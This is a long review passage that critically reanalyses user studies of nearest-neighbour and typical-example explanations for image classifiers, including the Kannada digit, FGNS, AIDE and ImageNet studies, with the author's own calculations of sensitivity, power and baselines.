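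Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the sets. Participants probably thought they had seen similar numbers of errors in both. From the percentages in the table, the average participant would have rejected about 7 of the 21 MNIST labels and 5 of the 21 Kannada labels, including one right label (own arithmetic). In the earlier MNIST experiments, trust fell mostly between one error and three or more, so a difference between five and seven might have little effect.

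### Telling right labels from wrong ones

The share of errors people identify depends partly on how readily they accept labels in general. Someone who rejected every label would identify 100% of the errors and know nothing about the digits. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. It measures the ability, called sensitivity, as

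d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right labels that people accept, and F is the share of wrong labels they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ is 0 if people accept wrong labels as often as right ones.

Ford and Keane do not report d′, but their percentages are enough to calculate it (own arithmetic):

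| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,140 / 1,144 = 0.997 | 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 | 2.70 | −0.74 | 3.4 |
| Kannada | 988 / 1,097 = 0.901 | 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 | 1.28 | 0.18 | 1.1 |

Someone with a d′ of 1.1 who saw one right and one wrong label side by side would pick the right one about 78% of the time, compared with about 99% for someone with a d′ of 3.4. The participants could therefore tell right Kannada labels from wrong ones to some extent, even though they accepted most of the errors.

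Participants accepted so many errors partly because they were biased towards accepting labels. Someone with the same sensitivity but no bias would have identified about 71% of both right and wrong Kannada labels, instead of 90% of the right ones and 43% of the wrong ones. The bias was no stronger than on MNIST. Its usual measure, minus half the sum of the two z values, is −0.98 for MNIST and −0.73 for Kannada, where negative values mean a bias towards accepting. The digits were clear enough for participants to overcome this bias in most cases on MNIST, but often not on Kannada.

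The MNIST figure is somewhat imprecise because z changes steeply near 100%. Four more rejections of correct labels would have lowered d′ from 3.4 to 3.2. The calculation also treats all participants as one person, which usually makes sensitivity look somewhat lower than the average individual's.

### The missing neutral ratings

The percentages leave out ratings of 3. In each set, 96 people rated 12 right labels, which should give 1,152 ratings. Ford and Keane counted 1,144 for MNIST and 1,097 for Kannada. The missing 8 and 55 ratings were presumably 3s. Including them lowers the share of right labels identified from 99.7% to 99.0% for MNIST and from 90% to 86% for Kannada.

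The effect on the errors is probably larger. Ford and Keane give no counts for them, but their 2025 study with the same script allows a rough estimate. In the group shown ordinary nearest neighbours, about 14% of judgements were neither right nor wrong, apparently because they were neutral. Half of the items were errors, so if people rated right labels neutral at the 2022 rate of about 5%, they would have rated about 23% of the errors neutral.

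For the 2022 study, this would mean that participants rejected about 33% of the Kannada errors, accepted 44% and were undecided about the rest. The paper's 43% would then overstate how often they identified an error. They would still have accepted more errors than they rejected, because leaving out the neutral ratings does not affect that comparison.

The difference in sensitivity also remains whichever way the neutral ratings (3s) are counted. If 23% of the ratings of Kannada errors and 10% of those of MNIST errors were neutral, counting every 3 as a refusal to accept the label gives a d′ of about 3.1 for MNIST and 1.2 for Kannada. Counting every 3 as an acceptance gives 3.2 for MNIST and 0.9 for Kannada.

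### What the examples added

Every participant in Ford and Keane's study saw neighbours with every item, so the study shows only how people with examples judged familiar and unfamiliar digits. It can't support either half of the paper's conclusion, that examples help people judge right labels in an unfamiliar domain but do not improve their accuracy on misclassifications. Without the neighbours, participants might have identified 25% of the Kannada errors, in which case the examples helped a good deal, or 60%, in which case the examples did harm.

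Three more Kannada digits from the predicted class could help a beginner recognise a mismatch by showing some of the ways people write that numeral. But the search picks the digits most like the query image, so they may instead persuade the beginner that the query belongs with them. A control group could still compare each digit with the centroid images from the introduction.

Without a baseline, the rate at which people agree with a model's errors can overstate how often the model misled them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a model's predictions. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those (77.5%). In 81 of the 93 cases, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had already been wrong, and only 12 were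 changes from right to wrong.

The baseline also shows that those 12 changes are not negligible. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses can have been right, so at least 31% of the diagnoses the pathologists got right alone changed for the worse when they saw the wrong prediction (own arithmetic). Both figures depend on having diagnoses made without the model's prediction. In the Kannada study, nobody knows how many of the accepted errors people would have accepted anyway.

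Showing half of the participants the Kannada items without neighbours would solve this problem. With 48 people in each group and the spread of ratings that Ford and Keane found, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a point in the ratings of errors. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.17 points in the MNIST experiments with the same probability would require about 365 people in each group (own arithmetic).

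### Knowing how much a digit can vary

Familiarity itself has a large effect, which agrees with research on perceptual expertise. Ford and Keane describe experiments in which fingerprint examiners matched prints faster and more accurately than novices, but lost this advantage on unfamiliar material such as upside-down faces. In another experiment, examiners did better than novices even when the prints were noisy and separated by a delay, which suggests that they did not depend on slowly comparing details.

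To judge how a digit has been classified, people need to know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes another one. English readers know that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and that a closed loop at the top would make it an 8. Someone new to Kannada can compare a digit with its printed form, but does not know which differences matter. Three neighbours from the predicted class show variation within that class, but not where the next class begins. Ford and Keane suggest that this is why examples might help people judge right labels but not wrong ones, which is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a study with a control group.

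The low rate at which people identified Kannada errors may reflect hard images as well as misleading labels. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that physicians were less accurate, and agreed less with one another, on skin images that several networks had misclassified.

### How experts and novices react to errors

People who don't notice errors have no reason to lower their trust. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with pictures of insects and other arthropods. They analysed answers from 111 people, about half with at least a year of university courses in entomology and half with little or no knowledge of it. Everyone reviewed the same 40 labels from a simulated classifier, 21 of them wrong. An entomologist drew the highlighted regions used as explanations. Some people saw all the right labels first, and others saw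 all the wrong ones first.

The order in which people saw right and wrong labels strongly affected the entomologists' trust but made no significant difference to the novices'. Entomologists who saw the errors first trusted the classifier less than any other group, and their trust stayed low when the labels improved. One wrote that the early mistakes "were too scandalous". Of the 28 entomologists who saw the right labels first, 21 said their trust had fallen as errors appeared. Novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy in either order and trusted it more on the final questionnaire.

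Nourani and colleagues attribute the novices' trust to their inability to detect the errors. The Kannada results make this explanation more believable because they measure detection directly and compare the same people on both digit sets. In the insect study, the groups may have differed in other ways, because most of the novices were computing students. But Ford and Keane's participants did not trust the classifier more on the unfamiliar digits. The insect classifier made 21 errors an entomologist could notice, while the two digit sets differed by only about two apparent errors.

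### Specialists shown similar past cases

Radiologists are a natural group for testing examples because they often look up earlier cases when a scan puzzles them. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, compared diagnoses made with and without examples, a comparison the Kannada study lacks. Each of 36 radiologists diagnosed eight MRI cases, four with a tool that retrieves similar past cases and four without it. In both conditions they could use other references, such as Google and the radiology site Radiopaedia. Accuracy was 74% with the tool and 63% without it, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049).

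The paper gives more prominence to a larger difference: radiologists were right in 71% of readings when they used only the tool and 56% when they used only ordinary references. This comparison is less fair because it leaves out readings in which they looked nothing up. Without the tool, there were 43 of these out of 144, usually because the radiologists recognised the disease at once, and they were right in about 80% of them (own arithmetic). Leaving these out makes the ordinary references look worse. With the tool available, radiologists looked nothing up in only 11 readings, so many easy cases remained in the tool's score.

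The same problem affects the breakdown by experience. Accuracy rose from 52% to 77% among radiologists with no experience of MRI scans of the eye socket, and from 56% to 67% among those with sufficient experience, but neither rise was significant. Most participants had little or no experience with these scans. They were trained to read images but were working on unfamiliar ones, which puts them somewhere between the two conditions of the digit study.

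The tool also differs from a nearest-neighbour explanation because it gives no diagnosis for the radiologist to accept or reject. It shows a range of diseases sorted by similarity, so a radiologist can compare the scan with several possible diagnoses. Ford and Keane's participants instead saw neighbours chosen to resemble the query and usually labelled with the network's answer. This difference could explain the better result with the tool. Even so, accuracy was lower when the tool was available in nine of the 48 cases. In three of those nine, two of the three radiologists without the tool were right and none of the three with it were. With so few radiologists per case, some drops like these will happen by chance.

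A smaller study of lung scans, *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, found a similar pattern. Two trainees and one expert were 53.6% accurate with retrieved cases and 35.7% accurate without them, a difference the paper describes only as a trend. *Mind the gap*, a review of such tools, warns that a similar case can mislead a radiologist unless there is reliable evidence for its diagnosis. The unusual zeros in MNIST could mislead people in the same way if they had been mislabelled.

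The examples seem to add less when the model also makes a prediction. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images in three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw similar parts of training images with heatmaps. Only the first improvement was significant. With ten people, the test the researchers used could reliably detect only a further reduction of about seven days or more (own arithmetic), so it could have missed a useful effect.

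The effect varied widely between clinicians, and some did worse with the examples. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved. None of the characteristics recorded beforehand, including clinical experience, predicted who would benefit. The task was also unfamiliar to them, since sonographers normally measure a foetus instead of judging its age by eye.

Evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people from wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which lay people followed an AI system's advice too readily, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites a study in which domain experts were more easily misled than other participants when accurate examples accompanied a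 wrong recommendation. Experts can see that an example is genuine and relevant, so they may find it more persuasive even when the recommendation is wrong.

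## Choosing different examples or marking parts of them

In the MNIST and Kannada studies, people saw the whole training images closest to the query image. Researchers from the same laboratory later tried two changes. In 2023 Kenny and colleagues marked the part of each image that mattered most to the label, which had little measurable effect apart from making a few debatable labels seem slightly more correct. In 2025 Ford and Keane replaced the closest training images with more typical ones, and people who saw these caught more errors.

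### Matching part of the query to part of a training image

When a network labels a leopard "cheetah" and the explanation is a photograph of a cheetah, people have to guess which similarity led to the label, such as the spots, the shape of the body or the grass. Kenny and colleagues' method draws a box around an important part of the image being classified and another around the matching part of a training image.

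The method works on the last stage of a convolutional network at which the image still has a layout. At that stage the image is a coarse grid, say 7 by 7, and each position (i, j) has its own list of numbers, C(i, j), which describes that part of the picture. The program then needs to know how much each position mattered to the label. In the user study it used class activation mapping (CAM), which multiplies the numbers at a position by the weights for the predicted class c and adds up the products:

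M(i, j) = C₁(i, j)w₁(c) + C₂(i, j)w₂(c) + … + C_d(i, j)w_d(c)

Many networks calculate each feature by averaging its values over the grid, so their class score equals the average of M over all positions, apart from the constant. CAM therefore takes the same contributions that COLE-HP compares and divides them by where in the image they come from.

The position with the highest M becomes the salient region of the query, and its list of numbers is ω. The program retrieves the 50 training images nearest to the query and looks through their grids for the closest match to ω:

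minimise ‖ω − C(n, i, j)‖ over all n, i and j, provided that M(n, i, j) > max(Mₙ) / α

Here n is the training image and max(Mₙ) is the highest importance of any position in it. The condition stops the program from choosing a part that looks right but plays no role in how the network classifies the training image. Kenny and colleagues set α to 5, so a position qualifies only if its importance is more than a fifth of the maximum. If the most important position in a photograph scores 10, a patch of sky that scores 1 can't be chosen, however well it matches.

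For networks without such a grid, a second version cuts each image into small patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and runs each patch through the network by itself. With ten neighbours to search, this version took about 60 seconds per explanation on an ordinary processor, compared with about 2 seconds for the grid version.

Kenny and colleagues chose CAM after comparing several ways of finding the important region. They covered either the region or everything else and measured how the score for the predicted class changed. CAM did best overall. On ImageNet, however, covering the region had little effect with any method, and covering superpixels had less effect than covering random regions. The researchers suggest that ImageNet photographs often contain several objects that the network can use. A box on such a photograph may mark only one of several parts that support the label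 equally well.

The researchers say the box in the training image shows where the network learned the feature. But the search finds the box by similarity, so this claim has the same weakness as the claim that whole neighbours influenced a label.

### What the boxes did to ratings

To test the boxes, Kenny and colleagues recruited 163 people on Prolific and asked them to rate the labels of 32 ImageNet photographs for correctness. The network had misclassified 24 of the photographs. The other eight had correct labels and served as attention checks, with one at every fourth position. Everyone saw a nearest neighbour with each misclassification, and boxes for half of the misclassifications.

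The researchers divided the 24 errors at random into an A-set and a B-set of 12 each, and swapped the sets between two groups of participants:

| | A-set | B-set |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 82 people | No boxes | Boxes |
| Group of 81 people | Boxes | No boxes |

The swap was necessary because people rated the B-set errors as more correct in general. According to a footnote in the paper, either group alone would have given a misleading result, because boxes would have seemed to raise ratings in one group and lower them in the other.

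One of the paper's two main results does not isolate the effect of the boxes. Kenny and colleagues conclude that highlighting affects how correct certain errors seem, because the B-set with boxes had a significantly higher mean rating (1.93) than the A-set with boxes (1.77, p = 0.03). But both means come from images with boxes, and the two sets contain different photographs rated by different people. The B-set's generally higher ratings are enough to explain the difference. Isolating the effect of the boxes requires comparing ratings of the same photographs with and without them.

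The other result does come from that comparison, for a few images. Seven of the errors, three in the A-set and four in the B-set, had mean ratings above 2. Kenny and colleagues call these "Right*" items, with the asterisk showing that the dataset counts the labels as wrong although people see some truth in them, as with the pot pie labelled "lemon". For the four in the B-set, the mean rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without.

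This rise of 0.21 points is weak evidence. The researchers used a one-tailed test (p = 0.036), which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test, which they used to compare the sets, would give a p-value of about 0.07, and the 95% interval for the rise runs from about −0.02 to 0.44 (own arithmetic). They also defined the Right* items after seeing the ratings. With two sets and two kinds of error, a rise could have appeared in four places. If the boxes had no effect, the chance of at least one significant rise would be nearly one in five (own arithmetic, treating the four as independent).

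Kenny and colleagues report no reliable effect of highlighting on the three Right* items in the A-set or on the plainly wrong labels in either set. Even if the rise in the B-set is real, it involves only four of the twelve images and would raise that set's mean by only 0.07. The study also can't show how boxes affect right labels, because the eight right labels were used only as attention checks.

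A higher rating for the pot pie makes sense because the participant can see that the label refers to something in the picture. The box in the query marks the lemon on the pie, and the box in the training image marks the pulp of another lemon. The researchers therefore describe the effect as better calibration, though they acknowledge that highlighting could make wrong labels seem less wrong. They could test which is happening by first asking other people to list everything they see in each photograph. If boxes improve calibration, they should raise ratings only for photographs where some people listed the network's label.

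Boxes might also help people notice when a network has a bad reason for its label. If a network labels a zebra "fence" and the box marks grass, people should rate the label lower. The study was unlikely to detect this effect because the 17 plainly wrong labels already had mean ratings of 2 or below. A better test would use images that people find hard to judge, where ratings could drop further.

Earlier evidence on highlighting is no stronger. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study by Goyal and others in which 26 people saw bird photographs or similar images with or without marked regions. Their accuracy was 71.1% without an explanation, 74.3% with important regions marked, and 77.8% when the marks showed what distinguished one class from another. None of these differences was statistically significant.

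### Close examples and typical examples

People still see the same image when parts of it are marked. Ford and Keane (2022) had given a reason to show a different image, since their participants accepted more of the network's errors on Kannada digits than they rejected when they saw the closest digits from the predicted class.

A simplified case shows why closeness can hide an error. Suppose digits differ in only one feature, so each has a position on a line. The most typical member of the predicted class is at 0, and the class's training images range from −5 to 5. The person compares the query with one example and notices the gap between them.

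| Query image | Position | Gap to the closest example | Gap to the typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, ordinary digit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right label, unusual digit | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong label, digit outside the class's range | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong label, digit that resembles the class | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The misclassified digit at position 6 looks nearly as well labelled as a correctly classified one when people see its closest example, a training image at 5. The typical example is always at 0, which makes the error easier to see. However, it also makes the unusual but correctly classified digit at 5 look wrong. Neither kind of example helps much with the misclassified digit at 2. Typical examples should therefore improve judgements when most errors lie at the edge of the predicted class and most correct classifications do not.

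Typical examples also reveal less about the cause of an error. If the network classifies a 6 as a 0, three ordinary zeros beside it don't show that the training data contains zeros shaped like sixes. That doesn't matter to someone who only has to accept or reject the classification, but a developer who wants to fix the network would learn more from the unusual zeros.

Explanations could also use examples near the boundary between two classes. Ford and Keane cite 2004 research on case-based reasoning which found that these can be more informative than the closest cases. Unlike a typical example, a boundary case shows how far a class extends, which beginners in Kannada do not know.

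### How people correct a misclassified image

Ford and Keane's case for typical examples rests partly on how people correct misclassified images. Delaney and colleagues gave 42 computer science students 50 MNIST digits that a network had misclassified, such as a 5 labelled as a 3, and told them both the network's label and the correct one. The students then used a simple drawing tool to add or erase pixels so that the network would label each digit correctly.

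Delaney and colleagues wanted to compare these drawings with counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the query that the network would classify differently. Many programs that generate them look for the smallest alteration that changes the label, on the assumption that a small change is easy for people to understand. Delaney and colleagues tested four such programs on the same 50 digits.

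The students changed the digits much more than three of the four programs did. The fourth, Revise, which builds its images with a generative model, changed them about as much as the students did. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. They changed the digits less than the other students, but still more than the programs designed to make minimal edits.

The students' corrected digits were also clearer examples of the right class. When the researchers ran the network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off, its average confidence in the intended label was 0.94 for the students' corrections and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the programs'. The students' digits were more similar to prototypes, which are training images chosen to represent their class. A pilot with five people and 30 rough drawings of objects gave similar results. When a network had labelled a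 helicopter "mushroom", people added rotor blades, while the programs changed a few scattered pixels.

Part of this typicality may come from the researchers averaging all the corrections of each digit into one image before most of the comparisons. An average of 42 drawings loses individual quirks, so it may look more typical than any single drawing. Averaging doesn't affect the finding that people make large changes. The averaged image can't be farther from the original digit than the drawings are on average, so averaging would make the students' changes look smaller than they were.

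The students did less well on some of the other measures. A simple classifier trained only on the 50 averaged corrections did barely better than one trained on the best program's images (relative scores of 50.05 and 49.25). On a measure of how well an image fits among its neighbours in the data, the students' corrections scored 0.06, below two of the programs (0.08 and 0.32).

The task may also have encouraged typical drawings. The students wanted the program to recognise a 5 and did not know how it separates 5s from 3s, so a clear 5 was the safest choice. Their choice doesn't show that people judge labels better when they see typical examples.

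The students moved the digit towards a typical member of the right class, whereas the neighbours of a misclassified image normally come from the wrong one. The equivalent help for a 5 labelled 3 would be a typical 5, but a program could choose to show one only if it had already detected that its label was wrong. The finding supports the idea that people think about classes in terms of typical members, but it only indirectly supports showing typical members of the predicted class, because people would have to notice that the query doesn't match them.

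### How FGNS chooses typical examples

Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection (FGNS) is the method that Ford and Keane designed to choose such examples. It has six steps, of which the first five prepare a description of each class:

1. The program takes 1,000 training images from a class and uses LIME to find the patches that matter most to the label. LIME hides different combinations of patches, 500 per image here, and fits a simple model to the changes in the network's output.
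2. It combines the results for the class and keeps patches that turn up often or in nearly the same place.
3. It checks the remaining patches with SAGE, a method that estimates importance across many images. A patch stays only if neutralising it makes the network noticeably less confident across the class.
4. It sorts the patches into seven groups by shape, keeps the one with the highest SAGE score from each group, and removes any that overlap almost completely.
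5. It builds a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel across all the training images in it: P_c = median(I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ).
6. When the network labels a query image as class c, the program ranks training images from that class by how little they differ from the prototype in the important patches, and shows the best three.

The score for a candidate image N in the last step is

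L(N) = ρ(‖M₁ ⊙ (N − P_c)‖² + ‖M₂ ⊙ (N − P_c)‖² + … + ‖M₇ ⊙ (N − P_c)‖²)

Each mask M is a grid with ones over an important patch and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it removes every difference outside that patch. The Kannada numeral *nālku*, for example, normally has a clear gap between its top curve and the end of the stroke. If a mask has ones over that area, a training image without the gap gets a high score and drops down the ranking. An unusual stroke elsewhere does not raise its score. The constant ρ, which the researchers set to 1, multiplies the whole sum, so it does not affect the ranking.

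The query image does not appear in this formula. It affects the result only through the predicted class and the choice of candidates, which Ford and Keane describe in two ways. In one description, the program ranks all the training images in the predicted class, so every digit labelled *nālku* would come with the same three pictures. In the other, COLE-HP first retrieves candidates from the predicted class and FGNS reorders them, so the pictures could vary with the query, depending on how many candidates COLE-HP retrieves.

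If the three pictures for each class are always the same, they serve as an illustrated key to the script, showing what the predicted numeral usually looks like but not why the network chose it for this particular digit. They could still help people check labels. They would also require much less computation, because the program could choose three pictures per class in advance and would never need to search.

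Ford and Keane measured distances for 50 right and 50 wrong labels. FGNS examples were farther from the query than COLE-HP neighbours (a mean distance of 6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). The ranking is meant to favour examples close to the prototype, so the second result mainly confirms that the program works as intended. Ford and Keane also report that the FGNS examples cluster more tightly and vary less, but they calculated these figures from the same distances to the prototype.

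The prototype limits where FGNS can work. Kannada-MNIST digits are centred and the same size, so a median of many images still looks like the numeral. A median of thousands of photographs of dogs in different poses would be a blur. Ford and Keane acknowledge that the method may be less effective on natural images. The preparation also takes a lot of computation. LIME alone requires about 500,000 runs of the network for each class (own arithmetic), and the researchers say that SAGE remains computationally demanding even after they shortened it.

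### Judgements with typical examples

Ford and Keane tested FGNS by showing 36 digits, half of them misclassified, to people who did not know Kannada. The digits came from six classes that the network often confused. One group saw three COLE-HP neighbours with each digit and the other saw three FGNS examples.

| | COLE-HP neighbours | FGNS examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of misclassifications | 2.83 | 2.49 |
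| Mean rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Mistaken judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per item | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

People who saw FGNS examples rated misclassifications 0.34 points lower, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.57 (own arithmetic). This drop is twice the size of the rise that COLE-HP neighbours produced in the MNIST experiments, and it is in the direction that helps people. Ratings of right labels were almost the same in both groups, whereas they should have fallen too if typical examples had only made people more suspicious.

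The gain of five percentage points in correct judgements is modest. It amounts to about two more digits out of 36, and the plausible range runs from almost nothing to nearly ten points (own arithmetic). Since the ratings of right labels hardly differed, most of the gain probably came from the errors. If both groups recognised 86% of right labels, the estimate for the 2022 study with neutral ratings counted, the group shown COLE-HP neighbours would have identified about 44% of the errors and the group shown FGNS examples about 54%. Even with FGNS examples, people would have accepted or been unsure about nearly half of the errors.

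People in the FGNS group were also almost three seconds faster per digit. Ford and Keane take this as a sign that typical examples are easier to use. But if FGNS showed the same three pictures for every digit with the same label, each set would have appeared six times on average, and people could have recognised it and stopped studying it. Comparing the first few digits with each label to the later ones would separate these explanations, because familiarity can't save time on the first appearance.

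Participants did not notice that the FGNS examples had helped. They rated helpfulness for misclassifications at 3.11 with FGNS and 3.27 with COLE-HP, a difference that was not significant. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Ford and Keane suggest that this may be an advantage, because people judged better without becoming more trusting of a system they did not understand. A researcher who relied on questionnaires would have missed the improvement.

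The study has no group without examples, which limits what we can conclude about typical examples. If people without examples would have rated the misclassifications 3.0, then both methods help, and FGNS helps more. If they would have rated them 2.3, then both methods do harm, and FGNS does less. The second case is plausible because *Play MNIST For Me!* found that people perceived misclassifications as more correct when given examples.

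The study also doesn't show whether the prototype, the patches or both matter in FGNS. A third group could see the three training images closest to the prototype, comparing whole images rather than patches. If that group did as well, most of the computation would be unnecessary. Another group could see the prototype itself.

A smaller problem is that the paper reports 98 participants, but its tests of the ratings have 98 within-group degrees of freedom. With two groups, that number should be two less than the number of people, so the analysis included 100. The trust and satisfaction tests also imply 100. Two extra people would hardly change the results, but the paper should explain where they came from.

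The Altered Neighbours Method in Ford's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), is an earlier attempt to improve on plain neighbours. Like FGNS, it aims to adapt the examples to work better when the network is wrong and the user lacks expertise.

### Different examples for right, wrong and ambiguous labels

FGNS uses the same rule whether a label is right or wrong. In 2024 Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, in *AIDE*, proposed choosing examples according to what the user wants to know. Their method starts with an influence function, the estimate of how much a training image helped or hurt a prediction. It then sorts influential images by two properties:

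| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the prediction | Support | Support by contrast |
| Opposes the prediction | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

For a right prediction, AIDE shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous one, it shows the "support" and "oppose" groups so the user can weigh one label against the other. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups.

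The program keeps only images with extreme influence, then builds a small set for each group. It looks for the set that maximises

the sum of (0.2 × influence + 0.8 × proximity) over the images, plus 0.5 × diversity

Influence is taken as an absolute value, proximity is similarity to the query, and diversity is one minus the average similarity between the chosen images. The high weight on proximity keeps out mislabelled or odd images that influence many predictions but have little in common with the query. The diversity term stops the program from showing several versions of the same picture, as a plain nearest-neighbour search easily can.

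Nematov and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a fish that a network had labelled "dog". The dog photographs that supported the label included people, and so did the fish photographs that opposed it. The fish photographs that supported the label through contrast had no people. This suggests that the network had learned to treat people as a sign of a dog. The researchers then found other photographs of fish with people that the network had misclassified. That fits the explanation, but a proper test would compare the error rates for fish photographed with and without people.

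They also tested whether AIDE could recover a rule they had planted in the training data. They relabelled short text messages containing a question mark so that most were labelled spam, then retrained the classifier. When AIDE explained a new message of that kind, 88% of its supporting examples followed the rule, compared with 52% for the influence function alone. For a rule about messages in French, the figures were 99% and 93%.

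AIDE chooses examples by intent, which is a problem when people have to judge whether a label is right. Someone must already know, or at least suspect, that the prediction is wrong before AIDE can show the examples for a wrong prediction. If the program used the ground truth to choose which examples to show, participants could tell whether the label was right by counting the groups on the screen. A fair study would have to show the same groups with every label or let participants choose which to open.

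In the user evaluation, Nematov and colleagues showed 33 unpaid volunteers, about half of them with advanced knowledge of machine learning, one explanation for each of the three intents. The volunteers already knew which predictions were right and wrong, so the evaluation did not test error detection. A caption told them how to read each group, and they then said how much they agreed that the explanation had helped them.

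Among the more advanced volunteers, 88% agreed that the explanation had helped them understand the wrong prediction, as did 67% of the others. Between 80% and 100% found the "support" group useful, depending on the intent and their knowledge, compared with 60% to 81% for the other three groups. When asked in general, everyone agreed that the contrast between groups had improved their understanding, so people seem to have endorsed the idea of contrast more readily than the particular images used to show it.

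Nematov and colleagues deliberately left out a comparison method because they feared that volunteers would guess which explanation the researchers preferred, since AIDE's has more parts than the alternatives. They recognise that giving each method to a separate group would avoid this, but they considered their sample too small. Ford and Keane's participants judged labels better with the FGNS examples than with the COLE-HP neighbours but rated them no more helpful, so favourable opinions of AIDE are weak evidence that it would help people find errors.

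## Whether examples help people accept right labels and reject wrong ones

Scoring whether people correctly accept or reject each label is a more direct test than asking for their opinions. Each participant sees an image and a label, with or without examples, and answers yes or no, so there are no neutral ratings to interpret. The two results that matter are the share of right labels people accept and the share of wrong labels they reject. Overall accuracy combines the two, so it depends on how many errors the experimenter chose to show.

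### Neighbours compared with heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared two kinds of explanation, three nearest neighbours from the predicted class and heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the label. The labels came from a network that classifies 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. In one experiment, 161 people saw ImageNet photographs, many of everyday objects. In another, 159 people saw photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Each person saw one kind of explanation and answered 30 scored questions.

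Before each question, everyone in the study saw a short definition of the label and three training images from the predicted class. The network had classified these images correctly with high confidence, but they were not chosen for their resemblance to the query image. For the question itself, the control group saw only the query image, the label and the network's confidence score. The study therefore measures what close examples add for people who have already seen other examples of the class. The table gives the mean percentage of correct answers.

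| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the noticeable-object heatmap, which a separate program produces without using the classifier. On dog images, they did significantly worse than the control group. Every group scored poorly on dogs compared with the roughly 67% that a person would have scored by rejecting every label, since the classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the images.

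Half of those errors were ordinary misclassified photographs, and half were adversarial images, which had been altered to fool the network. People shown nearest neighbours rejected 75% of the wrong labels on adversarial ImageNet photographs, about four percentage points more than the control group. On adversarial dog images, both neighbours and heatmaps tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

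The difference probably depends on how similar the classes are. When the network labels a bee-eater "lorikeet", the closest lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so people can see the error. When it confuses two similar breeds of dog, the closest examples look almost identical to the query, and a lay person can't see what is wrong. Ford and Keane's participants had the same difficulty with Kannada digits.

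Nearest-neighbour explanations worked better on ordinary photographs of dogs. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurately people would judge labels if right and wrong ones occurred in their real proportions. People shown neighbours would judge about 82.9% of labels correctly, more than people shown any other explanation. A simple rule that accepts every label with a confidence above 0.50 would be correct 81.1% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from a greater willingness to accept labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right.

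The dataset's labels also affect people's scores. People shown nearest neighbours misjudged some ImageNet photographs on which the network had middling confidence, and about 63% of those photographs had a debatable ground-truth label. Some of the answers scored as wrong may therefore have been sensible.

The same researchers tested 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. Knowing how the methods work did not remove the advantage of neighbours over heatmaps, but the groups were tiny and no group worked without explanations.

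### Plain neighbours and matching patches

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, marked the parts of the examples that matched the query image. They tested six conditions with about 60 people each on ImageNet, and the same six on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. Half of the labels were wrong. Before each question, everyone saw some images of the predicted class (six in the CUB conditions).

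Their classifier CHM-Corr works in four steps:

1. It finds the 50 training images closest to the query.
2. It divides the query into a grid of 49 patches and finds the corresponding patch in each of the 50 images.
3. It scores each training image by its five best-matching pairs of important patches and ranks the images again.
4. It outputs the most common label among the top 20.

The person sees five training images from the predicted class with the matching patches marked. The marked patches helped determine the label, whereas COLE-HP's explanation is post-hoc. A second classifier, EMD-Corr, also compares patches but matches them differently. For comparison, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier takes the most common label among the 20 closest images and shows up to five of them from the predicted class. The control group judged labels from an ordinary network without an explanation.

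| Explanation for bird labels | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
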